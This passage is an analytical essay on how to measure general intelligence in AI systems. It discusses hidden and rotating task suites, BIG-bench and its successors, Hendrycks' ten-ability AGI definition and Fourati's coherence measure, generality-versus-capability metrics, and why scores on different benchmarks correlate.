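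A longer list of tasks makes it more expensive to build a dispatcher that sends each task to a separate narrow system. Passing is therefore better evidence of generality, but a developer with enough money or cheap enough coding agents could still build one. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) distinguishes between task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation, which includes longer lists of known tasks, measures how well a system does particular tasks and suits systems built for them. Ability-oriented evaluation measures what a system could learn to do, which is what matters for a general system.

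Someone who only wants the tasks in a test suite done may not care whether the system doing them is generally intelligent. If a dispatcher had a good module for every job in an office, its lack of general intelligence would matter only when a new job came up. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on the group's podcast that many benchmarks could be combined into a "mega-benchmark", though it would be very expensive. He was more interested in whether doing well on one task would be strong evidence of doing well on another, as it is to some extent for people. His colleague Tom Adamczewski was less sure that this kind of generality is a single property. He said that learning a new video game quickly might be weak evidence of how well a model would do as an office temp.

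### Hidden tasks

Nobody can write a module for a task they don't know about, so hidden tasks are a better defence against dispatchers than a longer public list. They also allow a simple calculation. Suppose a system fails a proportion *p* of all the tasks in a pool. The chance that it passes *n* tasks drawn at random is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

A system that fails 3% of tasks has a 0.97^100 chance, or just under 5%, of passing 100 random tasks in a row. A system that does pass all 100 therefore probably has a failure rate below 3%. In general, if a system passes all of *n* random tasks, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 tasks. If it fails one task, that limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

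This limit applies only to tasks from the same pool. The weekday program would pass a test of 300 hidden dates, but that would be no evidence about other tasks. To learn about new kinds of task, the organisers have to hide the kinds as well as the questions, and then *n* is the number of kinds. A suite with ten hidden kinds of task and 1,000 questions of each has an *n* of 10. A system that passed all ten could still fail as many as 26% of other kinds.

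The organisers also need something to draw the kinds from. Schaul and colleagues, who proposed generating games from a description language, started from a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that takes this idea to its limit. The suite consists of every environment that a computer could simulate, and an agent's score is

**the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all environments**

*V* is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so no dispatcher could have a separate module for each. But nobody can calculate the score, for the same reason nobody can calculate Chollet's. Schaul and colleagues therefore restricted the suite to games and estimated the score from a random sample.

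They considered the objection that most random games would be meaningless. They answered that every agent would fail the impossible games and any reasonable agent would pass the trivial ones, so the remaining games would decide the ranking. This seems right for a ranking, but it doesn't make the 3/*n* limit meaningful, since a low failure rate is unimpressive if most of the games are trivial.

Secrecy has another weakness, which Burnham raised on the podcast. He imagined keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, one of boring office work and one of video games, and checking whether models improved on both at the same time. If they did, he would take it as a sign of something general. But a laboratory might by chance have bought training tasks that closely resembled one of the hidden benchmarks, and the testers wouldn't know.

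### Changing the tasks every year

In 2022, Metaculus proposed annual tests with new tasks each year that developers wouldn't see beforehand. It argued that static benchmarks are less useful for measuring generality because developers can optimise for them directly, and said that changing the tasks each year would help assess what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation. Metaculus wanted a numerical measure that could distinguish between even weakly general systems, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Forecasters would predict each year's results in advance.

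Under this plan, modules built for last year's tasks would be of little use to a developer. However, the organisers would have to keep inventing new kinds of task. If they returned to the usual exams, puzzles and games, developers could prepare for those formats without knowing the questions, as Sanghi and Dowe did with IQ tests.

It would also be hard to compare results from different years. If the best system scored 50% one year and 60% the next, AI might have improved or the tasks might have been easier. Running some of the older systems on the new tasks would help show which. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses overlaps in which systems took which tests to put many benchmarks on one scale. Suppose model A scores 90% on last year's test and 30% on this year's, and model B takes only this year's test and scores 60%. The method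 would rate the new test as harder and B as more capable than A, and it could estimate B's score on the old test. This works only to the extent that one scale of capability fits all the tests. If B had been built for this year's test alone, the estimate would be badly wrong.

### BIG-bench and its successors

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), released in 2022, is one of the most ambitious attempts to make a benchmark broader by adding tasks. About 450 people contributed 204 tasks, on subjects from chess to social bias. Many of the tasks have labels that link them to particular abilities, such as "causal reasoning". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) groups BIG-bench with SuperGLUE and Stanford University's HELM as suites that researchers created because language models had become too general for single tests. The paper objects that combining the results into one number discards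 the information needed to predict how a system will do on something new.

BIG-bench was a large suite, but its tasks were public. OpenAI found that parts of it had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of the model's results in 2023.

A smaller version from 2022, BIG-Bench Hard, kept 23 tasks on which no earlier language model had beaten the average human rater. In the paper that introduced it, one model beat the average rater on 17 of them when it wrote out its reasoning first. In 2025, researchers at Google replaced each of the 23 with a harder task to make BIG-Bench Extra Hard. A suite can evidently saturate much as a single test does, particularly when its makers choose tasks because current models fail them.

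A count of tasks can also exaggerate how many different things a suite measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compared models' scores on 19 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Scores on two of them, one about penguins listed in a table and the other about coloured objects, had a correlation of 0.93. Both tasks require looking up facts in a list, so in practice they are almost the same test. At the other extreme, scores on a task about whether sentences about sport are plausible had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores on one about working out who is telling the truth. Under the averaging formula, adding the first pair to a suite improves it much less than adding the second.

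### Ten abilities and one score

A suite can test a wider range of abilities if its makers start from a list of abilities instead of collecting whatever tasks people send in. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are related, and gives each a maximum of 10 points, so an AI that scores 100% would count as an AGI.

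| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that their definition is a specification of what a system must be able to do, with examples, rather than a dataset. Anyone can check a system against it by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Because there is no fixed list of questions, it is much harder to fit a system to the test, but two assessors who chose different questions could give the same model different scores.

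The list of abilities comes from studies of people, so the doubts about using IQ tests on machines apply here too. A person who scores well on general knowledge has shown an ability to learn and remember. GPT-5 got 9 points for general knowledge but none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

Fares Fourati objected to adding the points up, because a high score for one ability can then make up for a complete lack of another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that differ in how much they punish weaknesses. For *n* abilities with scores *s*, the average is

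**(the sum of sᵖ ÷ n)^(1/p)**

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores matter more. The formula is undefined at 0, but as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Suppose one system scores 60 on each of two abilities and another scores 100 and 20. Both have an ordinary average of 60, but the second has a geometric mean of about 45 and a harmonic mean of about 33.

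Fourati's final measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% on it and GPT-4 gets 7%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, a point above the figure in the table.)

The objection to the plain average is sound, but the 24% score depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5's zero for storing memories should make its geometric mean zero, whatever its other scores. Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would give about 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between those floors, yet the choice affects the result more than most of GPT-5's actual abilities do.

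Fourati also argues that the stricter measure agrees better with difficult benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-2, on which GPT-5 Pro scored about 18%. This is weak support, because a percentage of grid puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales and have no reason to match. An easier set of puzzles would also have given a different figure.

How much a weakness should count also depends on which ability is weak. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new long-term memories but can still reason and hold a conversation. Few people would say that person has zero intelligence, but the harmonic mean of the person's scores would be zero. The same weakness could be decisive for someone hiring an assistant for a year-long project. Publishing all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, lets readers decide how much each weakness matters.

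### Measuring generality separately from capability

Both of these scores combine how good a system is with how broad it is. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed measuring the two separately. By their definition, an agent is fully general if it can do all the tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. An assistant that could do every simple task but nothing harder would be very general but not very capable.

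Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two agents that each solve 62.5% of the questions in six tasks. The first gets some questions right in every task, while the second does well at four tasks and fails the other two completely. The researchers consider the second agent more general, even though the first agent's scores vary less across tasks. When the questions are sorted by difficulty and subject, the second agent is reliable on easy questions and fails mainly on hard ones. The first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject wrong.

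Both capability and generality can be calculated from a plot of an agent's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, which measures how far the curve is from a single sharp drop. Suppose tasks have four levels of difficulty. An agent that solves everything at levels 1 and 2 and nothing above has an area of 2, and so does an agent that solves half the tasks at all four levels. They are equally capable, but the first has no spread, so it has the highest possible generality.

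A generality score needs no comparison group, which avoids one of the main problems with IQ scores for machines. It would also expose some tricks, because a system that solves a few hard tasks with a special method but fails easy ones gets a low score.

The result still depends on the chosen range of tasks and measure of difficulty. In one of the paper's comparisons, simple learning programs came out as more general than people with similar capability, but only on the tasks in that test, and the programs could do almost nothing else. A program that solved every chess puzzle up to a certain difficulty would likewise have perfect generality over chess puzzles. The measure of difficulty matters because different things are hard for people and for models. A model that can do advanced mathematics but miscounts coffee mugs will have a large spread if people's results set the difficulty of the questions,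 but may look quite general if other models' results set it.

### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Current models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others, which would be unlikely if their skills were unrelated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), 131 of 133 benchmarks correlated positively with a single measure of general capability.

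This is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks with the Rosetta Stone method. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It warns that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. This is an advantage in a measure of generality, because a grid solver that had to take all 41 benchmarks would fail most of them.

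Several other studies also find one dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) attributed 74.5% of the variance shared by 12 benchmarks to one factor. The two results aren't independent, because both studies used scores from the company Artificial Analysis.

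Results are less consistent for agent benchmarks. In *Messier* (2026), which compares more than 160 models on them, the first component explained only 25.0% to 33.5% of the variance, depending on which benchmarks were included. When the paper combined the benchmarks into five groups, the figure rose to 54.8%, perhaps because combining them averages out some of each one's peculiarities. The much higher figure in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* came from only eight models, chosen to cover a wide range of capability.

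That choice matters, because a wide range makes almost any two measures correlate. Among children aged 4 to 16, taller children know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age, but the relationship is much weaker among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI makes the same point about models, noting that one from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on nearly everything. Zhu found that the main factor followed release dates fairly closely. Removing the effect of release date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 sets of results, the true fall could have been zero. Model size has a similar effect. Adjusting for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard data from 0.64 to 0.48.

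These adjustments probably remove some real ability too, since newer and larger models are often more capable. Even so, a moderate positive correlation remains and still needs an explanation.

High correlations don't show that the scores measure ability, because shared gains also make benchmarks agree. In the averaging model, the correlation between two tests is

**(1 + sr²) ÷ (1 + r²)**

A correlation of about 0.73 could mean that gains are small and unrelated, with *r* at 0.6 and *s* at 0. The average of many tests would then be an almost perfect guide to ability. Or the gains could be large, with *r* at 2 and two-thirds of their variance shared, and the average's correlation with ability could then never exceed 0.52. It is impossible to determine which is true from the benchmark scores alone.

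Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives reasons to take shared gains seriously. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise them for benchmarks they know about. Neither practice has a real equivalent when psychologists test people. Krakauer also found that the first component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later ones, when companies began to release models specialised for reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

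Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want all of them and companies can afford to provide them. A model in the contingent world would partly resemble a dispatcher, but with a single set of weights instead of separate modules.

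The early history of language models supports the deep explanation, because training them only to predict the next word made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks. The article's main evidence for the contingent explanation is a second, smaller component in the scores. Models that rank high on it are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and that skill didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The article calls this only a bit of evidence, and the component was barely distinguishable from noise. It treats companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though that training might also improve performance on other tasks.

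A more direct test would be to find a task unlike anything in the models' training and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outside researchers can't easily do this, because they don't know what the companies have trained their models on.
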